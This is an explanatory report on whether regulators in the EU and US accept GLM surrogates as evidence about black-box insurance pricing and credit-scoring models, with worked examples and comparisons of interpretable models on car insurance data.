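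For insurers in the European Union, the main text is the *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) from EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions authority. The EU's AI Act will add binding duties for systems it classes as high-risk, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. In the United States, the states regulate insurance with guidance from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), whose newest tool is the *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement*. Large US banks follow the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued jointly with two other bank regulators.

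| Text | Covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EIOPA Opinion | EU insurers' AI systems, except high-risk and prohibited ones | Guidance since 6 August 2025 |
| AI Act, high-risk duties | Credit scoring, and life and health insurance pricing, for individuals | Binding from 2 December 2027 |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Automated decisions about people in the EU | Binding since 25 May 2018 |
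| NAIC guidance on GLMs and on tree models | State reviewers of rate filings | Guidance since 2020 and 2022 |
| NAIC model bulletin on AI | Insurers in states that issue it | Guidance since December 2023 |
| NAIC supplement | Insurers that a state examines | Pilot in 2026, with adoption planned for the fall meeting |
| Federal Reserve guidance | Mainly US banks with over $30 billion in assets | Guidance since 17 April 2026 |
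| Regulation B | US lenders | Binding; the duty to give reasons dates from the 1970s |

### Insurance pricing in Europe

The AI Act treats insurance pricing as high-risk only for life and health cover, so a motor insurer's GBM falls under the EIOPA Opinion. In the Opinion, EIOPA explains how existing insurance laws apply to AI and adds no new requirements. Those laws already require proportionate risk management for any mathematical model, whether or not it counts as AI.

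EIOPA expects insurers to be able to give authorities "a global and comprehensive explanation about the functioning of the AI system". Such an explanation mainly covers which inputs the model uses and the average effect of each. A surrogate's table is global, but hardly comprehensive if it omits inputs and interactions that the GBM uses. EIOPA also allows tools that explain a model from the outside, provided that insurers document and address the tools' "assumptions and limitations". For a surrogate, those should include the largest price gaps and the errors by group. A surrogate reported with those figures would probably satisfy this part of the Opinion, but a bare table of coefficients would not.

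EIOPA also lists the option of using complex AI only to challenge and fine-tune a traditional model. Henckaerts and colleagues intended maidrr to be used this way, but an insurer that keeps the GBM in production and files the GLM as a report is not using it this way.

Several other expectations call for information that a surrogate doesn't contain. EIOPA wants records that show which model is in use and allow "reproducibility and traceability". Its examples include the code of every model in production and, for high-impact uses, the training data, the settings and the random seeds. A surrogate can't meet this expectation because it can't show how the insurer produced the GBM.

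On the treatment of groups, EIOPA expects insurers to make reasonable efforts to remove unlawful proxies and to monitor outcomes regularly. It cites European Commission guidance on sex discrimination, which allows motor insurers to price by engine size even though men drive more powerful cars on average. The guidance does not allow them to price by a driver's height or weight. A surrogate would help a supervisor spot a row for body weight, if the insurer had kept that row. It would not show how much of a permitted input's effect comes from inferring the customer's sex.

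A supervisor also has to choose a fairness measure before testing. Some of EIOPA's examples require equal results for each group, which can conflict with charging the same price for the same risk. If women in a portfolio have fewer accidents, an insurer can't both charge by risk and charge men and women the same on average.

Testing for ethnic bias also requires sensitive data. Previously, the AI Act gave only providers of high-risk systems a legal basis for using it to detect and correct bias. The amending regulation, in force since July 2026, extends that basis to firms that deploy high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems, in exceptional cases and "where strictly necessary". A motor insurer may therefore have a lawful way to compare prices between ethnic groups, which it couldn't do with the surrogate alone.

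In a July 2025 paper summarised by FSI, the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) says insurers should make sure that a system can "fail safely or escalate to human intervention" if it can't provide enough confidence in new or unexpected conditions. A surrogate can help the insurer find cases where it diverges from the black-box model, but sending those cases to an underwriter requires a rule in the live system.

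Customers can also ask how the AI influenced a decision that materially affects them, and EIOPA wants the answer in "simple, clear and non-technical language". IAIS gives the example of telling a customer that driving history had a 40% impact on the premium, the type of vehicle 30% and location 20%. An insurer could calculate such percentages from a surrogate in seconds, but they would explain the surrogate's price, which was 36% away from the GBM's for the invented high-risk Belgian driver.

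### What the AI Act will add

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes evaluating people's creditworthiness, except to detect fraud, and pricing life and health insurance. The duties for these uses were due to start in August 2026, but the EU deferred them for uses including credit assessment, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The Act also exempts systems already in use when the duties begin, unless they later undergo "significant changes in their designs", although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A private bank that introduced a GBM in November 2027 and did not significantly change its design could stay outside the duties indefinitely. It isn't obvious whether routine retraining would end the exemption. FSI raises a similar problem with rules for changes to financial models, since it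 is unclear what counts as a change when a model updates itself on new data. Comparing the old and new predictions would show how much the decisions had changed, but not whether the design had changed in the legal sense.

Once the duties apply, a high-risk system must be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". A surrogate could help a bank that buys its scoring model from another company, because it would show roughly how each input affects the score. The Act also requires technical documentation, automatic logs, checks for bias in the data, and an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. A surrogate is at most a small part of the evidence for these duties, because they concern the system in use, how it treats groups and how it behaves in unfamiliar conditions.

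The Act also gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. This right is outside the postponed chapter but depends on that chapter's high-risk classification, so it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027. An explanation based on a surrogate could be wrong about the main elements of the decision for the person who asks.

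Under the amended Act, public bodies that enforce rights such as non-discrimination can go through the authority that supervises the market to obtain documentation that firms keep under the Act, when they need it for their work. An equality body could use this power to ask for the logs and test results behind a surrogate, so it would not have to rely on the firm's own summary.

### Rate filings and AI reviews in the United States

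State reviewers ask different questions about GLMs and tree models. The NAIC's 2020 guidance directs them to a GLM's coefficients and to measures of statistical significance, such as p-values and confidence intervals. Its 2022 guidance on tree models focuses on plots of each input's effect and on reproducible rates.

If an insurer charges what a GBM predicts but files a GLM surrogate, a reviewer who uses the questions for GLMs will examine the wrong model. The p-values and confidence intervals in a maidrr table concern the claims, not the GBM. The reviewer should use the questions for tree models instead. For those, a surrogate can supplement the plots of average effects, but it can't meet the request for reproducible rates unless it matches the GBM exactly for every customer.

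The NAIC's model bulletin covers the management of AI more broadly. It guides insurers on using AI within existing law and is "not a model law or a regulation", as InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams* points out. The properties it lists for assessing predictive models include "interpretability, repeatability, robustness", traceability and drift. A surrogate helps with interpretability, but the insurer has to test the system itself to show that it gives the same answer twice or that its predictions haven't drifted.

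The newer supplement gives examiners questions to ask about a firm's AI. An early draft, NAIC's *AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot* (2026), describes it as a way to understand how insurers use AI and assess whether their governance can manage the risks. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* reports that twelve states joined the pilot, including California, Florida and Pennsylvania. Some added the questions to scheduled examinations, and others sent them as a separate questionnaire.

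Regulators in the pilot want to know a system's purpose, its data sources, its training data and how the insurer validated it. A surrogate could support the answer on validation, but most of these questions are about how the insurer built and manages the system. According to PYMNTS, the supplement isn't a certification or rating, so even an insurer with good answers couldn't claim that a regulator had certified its model.

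The tool has changed during the pilot. The planned revisions included tighter wording on materiality, which affects which systems an insurer must report on (NAIC, 2026). Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reports that NAIC also broadened the pilot's scope. According to a summary of changes to NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*, examiners will still use their existing handbooks to decide which insurers to question.

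Individual states may go further. *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (Rodriguez, 2026) reported on 4 December 2026 that insurers there would also need a way to halt unauthorised actions by AI. If the state adopts the proposal, a surrogate built once for a filing would not count as ongoing testing, though recalculating its fidelity every quarter could contribute. California is at an earlier stage. Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026) describes a request for information from insurers and the public.

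### Model risk at US banks

The US bank guidance of April 2026 replaced a framework from 2011. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the agencies also withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit scoring models and a booklet on model risk for bank examiners. FSI's September 2025 paper cites that booklet as requiring a judgement about whether a model's explainability suits its use, but the example is no longer current.

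The new guidance "does not set forth enforceable standards", and banks won't face criticism merely for departing from it. They can still face action for breaking the law or for unsafe practices that result from poor model risk management. The guidance covers a GBM that scores loan applications but excludes generative AI, so a language model that reads application letters is outside its scope. The agencies plan to request information on AI models, including generative ones, according to KPMG (2026).

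A bank validating a model would normally examine the theory behind it. Where this is impractical, the Federal Reserve guidance suggests "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models". A GLM can serve either purpose. The bank can fit it to the black box's predictions to help show which inputs matter and their average effects, or to actual loan defaults to benchmark the black box's accuracy. A GLM from maidrr mixes the two approaches, so the bank should explain which purpose it is meant to serve.

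Validation also includes comparing a model's output with actual outcomes and monitoring whether the model still works as the bank's clients and products change. A surrogate's fidelity can't replace either check because it doesn't depend on real defaults.

Another gap is that the guidance's definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic and "deterministic rule-based processes", so it may not cover a fixed rule that turns a score into a refusal. The agencies still expect banks to choose suitable controls for whatever the guidance doesn't cover. A surrogate for the score would also leave out this rule, so a supervisor has to ask for the rules as well.

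A surrogate may be most useful when a bank buys a model from a vendor that won't disclose the code. The bank is still responsible for understanding the model's design and limits, and could query the model to build a surrogate. But the central bank of the United Arab Emirates, in guidance that FSI cites, states that a firm must not treat an outside model as fit for purpose unless it fully understands the model. A surrogate gives only a partial understanding, so it wouldn't meet that standard.

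### Reasons for one refusal

A US lender that refuses a credit application must give the applicant its reasons or say that the applicant can request them. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, requires the statement of reasons to be specific and to indicate "the principal reason(s) for the adverse action". The official commentary adds that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender therefore needs the reasons that applied to each refused applicant in the model that made the decision.

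Suppose a lender's black box takes 30 points off for using an overdraft and ignores savings. Five in six applicants without savings have used an overdraft, and nobody with savings has. A surrogate that includes savings but not overdrafts would take off 5/6 × 30, or 25 points, for having no savings. Here is how the two models score an applicant who has no savings and has used an overdraft:

| | Black box | Surrogate |
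|---|---|---|
| Starting score | 100 | 100 |
| Used an overdraft | −30 | Not in the table |
| No savings | 0 | −25 |
| Score | 70 | 75 |
| Decision, with a pass mark of 80 | Refuse | Refuse |

Both models refuse the application, so a comparison of decisions would count this case as a match. But if the lender took its reason from the surrogate, the notice would cite a lack of savings, which the black box ignores. That would break the rule and could harm the applicant, who might spend a year building up savings, keep using the overdraft and then be refused again.

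The lender can catch this mistake by changing one input at a time in the black box. Giving the applicant savings leaves the score at 70, while removing the overdraft raises it to 100. The lender could use the surrogate to choose which inputs to try first, as long as the notice relies on the black box's own scores. This check can fail when either of two problems would be enough for a refusal, because the applicant would still be refused if only one were fixed. The lender should then change both together.

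The commentary to Regulation B allows several methods for choosing the reasons a lender gives for denying credit. One compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average points of applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark. This is simple subtraction if the lender decides with a GLM. A GBM doesn't assign separate points to each factor, so the lender needs another method that gives substantially similar results. Good overall fidelity to the GBM wouldn't prove that a surrogate gives such results.

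The AI Act's duty has been delayed, but the GDPR already imposes a comparable one. It entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice applied this to a credit assessment that had led a phone company to refuse an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied". Providing a complex formula would not be enough, but explaining how different personal data would have changed the result could be. A surrogate's table is easier to read than such a formula, but the principles it shows may not be the ones actually applied.

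FSI distinguishes between explaining how a model works overall, which mainly interests developers and regulators, and explaining one output, which mainly interests customers. For the second, it gives the example of telling an applicant that they were refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have received one on £45,000. A lender can verify this by querying the black box once. If the lender takes the threshold from a surrogate instead, the applicant may reach the stated income and still not qualify.

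### Has a supervisor accepted a surrogate?

The EIOPA, FSI and Federal Reserve texts cite no case in which a supervisor accepted or rejected a GLM surrogate as evidence about a black box in use, so an insurer can't use them as precedent for filing a surrogate. State rate filings or confidential examinations may contain examples.

Supervisors' public comments are mostly about explanation tools in general. The IAIS suggests that supervisors could allow a complex system only if the firm uses tools such as Shapley values or LIME. It also wants firms to recognise the limits of these tools, and suggests simpler models where the risks are high or the tools fall short. The French supervisor's report on its 2021 exercise discusses global surrogates, but the exercise was not a decision on whether a bank could use its model.

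There is no official pass mark for fidelity either. FSI says that no universally accepted measure shows whether an explanation is correct or complete, and that the threshold depends on the context and the assessor's requirements. It also warns that an explanation may not hold for a wider population than the one used to produce it. An insurer reporting an R² of 0.94 would therefore still have to persuade the supervisor that this is good enough for the decision at hand.

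### How much explanation to demand

Financial firms argue that supervisors' demands should be proportionate to the risk. Explainability is the AI issue they raise most often with regulators, according to a 2025 industry survey cited by FSI. US trade groups criticised NAIC's evaluation tool before the pilot began (Hilton, 2025, *NAIC’s 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*). The firms' best argument is that strict rules could keep out models that measure risk more accurately, which would hurt customers too.

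Regulators have accepted much of this. EIOPA has "very limited" expectations for systems with little effect on customers or the insurer. If firms can't fully explain a complex system and it has no suitable alternative, EIOPA lets them compensate with human oversight and better data management. FSI points out that under existing guidance a model's opacity can raise its risk rating, so the models that are hardest to explain can face the strictest demands for explanation.

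FSI therefore suggests letting firms use some complex models that fall short of the standard, provided the shortfall is limited and the models perform "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. In return, firms would accept safeguards such as frequent stability tests and circuit breakers, which stop a model automatically in extreme situations. FSI also wants developers to justify choosing a complex model over a simple one, and recommends using several explanation methods where one isn't informative enough. A surrogate could be one of those methods, but firms would still need the other safeguards.

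Consumer advocates object that a review of procedures may not reveal what happens to customers. The Center for Economic Justice, a US consumer group, has long urged regulators to have insurers test actual outcomes for racial bias. A surrogate meets this demand no better than a governance questionnaire, because the test needs the prices people pay and information about the groups they belong to.

Insurers, especially small ones, can reasonably object to the cost of long questionnaires and extensive archives, but measuring a surrogate's errors costs very little. Proportionality doesn't necessarily mean lenient treatment of motor pricing, because EIOPA's criteria for judging a system's impact include the number of customers affected and whether the insurance is compulsory by law, as motor liability cover is across the EU.

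## Is it better to deploy the surrogate itself?

An insurer can avoid most of the difficulties with surrogates by using the GLM itself to set prices. The supervisor then reads the model that sets the prices (apart from layers such as margins and price floors), and fidelity to the GBM no longer matters for the audit. A GLM table also lets the supervisor draw conclusions about every possible customer, including people nobody has insured yet. In the Norwegian table, the highest possible prediction is about 0.21 claims a year, for a young woman in the High+ region with no distance limit, which anyone can confirm by multiplying four numbers. For a GBM with many inputs, checking random cases can't rule out a much higher prediction somewhere.

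### The case for readable models

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) made an early case for using readable models instead of explaining black boxes. Its central argument is that "explanations must be wrong". If a simple explanation matched the black box completely, the firm could use the explanation and discard the black box. Any other explanation is wrong in some cases. If it is right for 90% of people, nobody can tell from the explanation alone who is in the other 10%. A firm that uses both also has to troubleshoot two models instead of one.

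Rudin disputes that readable models have to be less accurate. When the data are tables of meaningful inputs, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. In a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained more by reading the models to find and correct problems in the data.

The most striking example concerns COMPAS, the proprietary reoffending score, which uses more than 130 factors. A readable model predicts an arrest within two years for three groups:

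- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences

On the Broward County data, these three rules were about as accurate as COMPAS. They also give staff fewer chances to make clerical mistakes. If staff enter each of 130 factors wrongly 1% of the time, 73% of forms contain at least one error. A defendant can also see that the first rule uses sex, and object.

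However, a yes-or-no forecast is a lenient test for a pricing model. Two models can agree on who is likely to be arrested but still disagree about the exact risk, and an insurer's prices depend on the exact risk.

Rudin considers two possible mandates. The stricter would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well. The weaker would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

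### What an insurer could lose

The obvious objection to deploying the surrogate is lost accuracy. Israni, Daly and colleagues (2026) compared machine-learning models with GLMs on two open insurance datasets and found that the machine-learning models consistently performed better, though no single model was always best. For maidrr, the average loss of accuracy was only 0.64%, but even a small loss can be expensive in a competitive market.

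Suppose two equally common kinds of driver cost €350 and €450 a year to insure. One insurer uses a GLM that doesn't distinguish between them, so it charges both €400. A rival uses a GBM that does, and charges each kind what it costs. The cheaper drivers move to the rival and the more expensive ones move to the first insurer, which loses €50 a year on each. This harms the first insurer even if its GLM's average error across the whole market is only slightly larger than the GBM's. A mandate that applied to every insurer would reduce the problem, because no rival could gain this advantage by using a black box when a readable model can match it.

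Another commercial concern is that competitors could copy a published table, but a company can keep the table confidential and still let the supervisor read it. Rudin is concerned with companies that sell predictions. They could hardly charge for three rules that anyone can apply, so they have little incentive to offer such simple models, and Rudin sees no way to change that except through policy.

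Inputs such as photographs of damage, application letters or second-by-second driving records don't fit into a short table. Rudin accepts that deep learning brings major gains in computer vision, but argues that designers can make such models partly readable without losing accuracy. An insurer could also use a neural network to turn the driving records into a score, then give that score a row in the GLM. The GLM would stay readable, but the supervisor would have to audit the network that produces the score.

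Readable models also take more work to build. Rudin concedes this, but considers the extra analyst time worth spending to avoid a flawed model in a high-stakes decision.

### A test on French car insurance

Krúpová and colleagues compared ten models on French accidental damage cover from 2012 to 2021. They had about 5 million records for the number of claims and 100,000 for the cost per claim, and kept 20% of each for testing.

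Their main candidate was the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which adds up one curve per input. It builds each curve from many small trees, working on one input at a time, so the curves stay separate. A second version also includes heatmaps for several pairs of inputs.

The reference model was a GLM built much like a maidrr surrogate, but from the simpler EBM rather than a black box. The researchers grouped values by the EBM's partial dependence and skipped maidrr's search for interactions. The table shows each model's deviance on the test data (lower is better) and its difference from the reference GLM's.

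| Model | Cost per claim | Difference | Number of claims | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM with categories from the EBM | 0.7364 | | 0.3339 | |
| EBM without pairs | 0.7356 | −0.1% | 0.3337 | −0.1% |
| EBM with pairs | 0.7318 | −0.6% | 0.3336 | −0.1% |
| GAMboost (another additive model) | 0.7353 | −0.1% | 0.3303 | −1.1% |
| XGBoost | 0.7332 | −0.4% | 0.3338 | 0.0% |
| Neural additive model | 0.7447 | +1.1% | 0.3349 | +0.3% |

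XGBoost, the black box, did not have the lowest error in either column. For the cost per claim, the EBM with pairs had the lowest error of all ten models, so choosing XGBoost would not have made the insurer's predictions more accurate.

The differences look tiny because most of the deviance comes from chance. Predicting the same cost for every claim gives a deviance of 0.8029. The GLM lowers this by 8.3% and the EBM with pairs by 8.9%. The EBM's improvement is therefore about 7% larger, which might well matter to an insurer.

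The significance tests are inconclusive. In a test that compares average losses, no model was significantly better than the GLM on claim costs. But the GLM was significantly better than XGBoost in the same test, which is hard to reconcile with XGBoost's lower deviance. A different test, which covers the whole range of predictions, favoured both XGBoost and the EBM with pairs over the GLM.

The study may also understate what a black box can do, because Krúpová and colleagues had already narrowed the data to eight inputs for each task, which left XGBoost fewer complex patterns to find. On the other hand, they suggest that adding the EBM's most useful pairs of inputs could improve the GLM, but they did not try this.

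*An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (Laub, Pho and Wong, 2025) had more success with a neural additive model, which gives each input its own small neural network. The version tested on Belgian motor policies used seven inputs and five pairs of those inputs. It had the lowest error of seven models, but its negative log-likelihood, another measure of prediction error, was only 0.2% below the neural network's, 0.3% below the GBM's and 0.4% below the GLM's. With a single test set, gaps this small could easily be luck.

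Their model can also satisfy rules that a supervisor might want. For example, they forced predicted claims to rise with the bonus-malus level. But like maidrr, it can include an interaction between two inputs only if each input matters on its own, so it can miss effects that cancel out on average.

### How a faithful copy loses accuracy

A surrogate can be a close copy of a good model and still be a poor model to deploy. In the medical cost data that *Faithful to What?* examined, a linear surrogate had a fidelity of 0.92 to a neural network. The R² values for predicting the actual costs were:

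| Model | R² for actual costs |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Linear model trained on the costs | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate trained on the network's predictions | 0.67 |

The surrogate lost the network's entire advantage and did worse than a linear model that had never seen the network. An invented example with four equally common kinds of driver shows how this can happen. The two simple models add one effect for age and one for the car:

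| Driver | Average cost | Black box | Surrogate | Simple model trained on costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, powerful car | €450 | €470 | €440 | €420 |
| Young, small car | €270 | €290 | €320 | €300 |
| Old, powerful car | €270 | €250 | €280 | €300 |
| Old, small car | €210 | €190 | €160 | €180 |
| Average squared error | | 400 | 1,300 | 900 |

The surrogate's fidelity is 0.92 because its predictions are always €30 away from the black box's, which range from €190 to €470. That €30 is the interaction between age and car, which the surrogate omits and which makes the black box better than a simple model trained on costs. The black box also charges young drivers €20 too much and old drivers €20 too little, and the surrogate, unlike the simple model, copies this error. So the surrogate has both the simple model's error and the black box's, and its squared error is the sum of theirs.

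The drop in the medical data is surprisingly large. If both linear models were least-squares fits to the same cases, a drop from 0.78 to 0.67 would mean that about 85% of the network's squared error followed a straight-line pattern in the inputs, and a simple correction would have made the network almost perfect. Differences between the training and test data may therefore explain part of the drop.

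Which model predicts better can also change while fidelity stays the same. In the paper's California housing experiment, the network was trained only on middle-income areas. In those areas, the linear surrogate's error in predicting prices was 38% larger than the network's. In the richest tenth of areas, the surrogate's error was 9% smaller.

An insurer that plans to deploy a GLM should therefore fit it to real claims, as maidrr does, and judge it by its accuracy on new claims. Fitting it to the black box's predictions makes sense only if the GLM is meant to describe the black box. The SOA article suggests deploying a surrogate fitted to predictions, but warns that it can lose predictive power because it isn't fitted to the actual claims.

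### What still needs auditing

A deployed GLM can still contain traces of the black box, such as maidrr's category that combines Mazda and Jeep. Fitting the GLM to claims gives the category a reasonable average, but if the GBM was wrong about Jeeps, their owners may pay for the claims of Mazda drivers, or the reverse. The insurer should check on held-out claims whether splitting or merging categories improves predictions. Lindholm and Palmquist include such a check, and report that their GLMs predict almost as well as the GBMs they are based on.

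An insurer can also form the categories without a black box, as *Neural networks for insurance pricing with frequency and severity data* does for its benchmark GLM. The modeller fits smooth curves to the claims, including some interactions, uses a regression tree to cut the curves into categories, and then fits a GLM with those categories as inputs.

Proxies remain a problem too. Rudin expects bias to be easier to detect and debate in a readable model, but the supervisor still needs data on group membership to measure it.

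The size of the table also matters. Ten inputs with five categories each need only 41 coefficients, but they produce almost 10 million different prices. Rudin cites research suggesting that people can handle about seven things at once. *Model Transparency and Interpretability* distinguishes three properties: a sparse model has few parameters, a person can work through a simulatable model by hand, and a modular model has parts that make sense separately. A GLM with hundreds of rows is not sparse, but it may still be modular and simulatable. The supervisor can use software to list the extreme prices and the categories with few claims.

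Even a row that fits the claims perfectly may be misleading. The same survey describes a model in which pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of death. Their risk was lower because they received more aggressive treatment, so a doctor who treated them less because of the model would have put them in danger. A reviewer can see such a row in a readable model, but needs to know enough about the subject to question it.

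The insurer should record any manual changes to the table. Overriding an absurd multiplier, like the 0.0001 in the Belgian demonstration, is sensible, but an insurer that can do this can also raise any other multiplier. The supervisor should ask for the table before and after the changes, with a reason for each one, and refit the GLM from the claims to confirm the original table.

### Three options for a firm

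| | GLM in production | Another readable model in production | Black box with a surrogate report |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the supervisor reads | The pricing model | The pricing model | An approximation of it |
| Accuracy | Often slightly below a GBM's | About equal to XGBoost's in the French study | That of the black box |
| Reasons for one price | Rows of the table | Points on curves and heatmaps | Further queries to the black box |
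| Suitable inputs | Tables of meaningful inputs | The same | Also images, text and raw recordings |
| Extra audit work | Origin of the categories | Shape of the curves and heatmaps | Fidelity, by group and after every update |
| Installation | Often easy in existing insurance software | May need new software | Often needs new infrastructure and expertise |

All three need checks for proxies, manual changes and whatever happens between the model and the bill.

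An EBM is harder to read than a short GLM. In the French study, each curve for the cost per claim could have up to 32 steps and each heatmap up to 1,024 cells. With about seven pairs of inputs, the supervisor could have as many as 7,000 numbers to read, compared with 12 in the Norwegian table. But the supervisor can plot them, and they describe the model exactly. In one customer's prediction that Krúpová and colleagues examined, XGBoost combined up to eight inputs at once, while the EBM never combined more than two.

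For ordinary car insurance data, these results favour a readable model in production. The GLM is the natural choice if its accuracy is close enough to the black box's, and an EBM if the insurer needs slightly more accuracy. A black box with a surrogate report is easier to justify when the inputs don't fit into a table, or when the black box clearly predicts better on new claims. The insurer should have to show how much money that advantage is worth, with a margin of error, compared with the best readable model it could build.

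An insurer that deploys a GLM can still keep its GBM for research, a use that Rudin accepts. The insurer could list the customers for whom the two models disagree most and compare both predictions with later claims. If the GBM proves more accurate for young drivers of powerful cars, for example, the actuaries can add an interaction between driver age and car power to the GLM, where the supervisor will see it.
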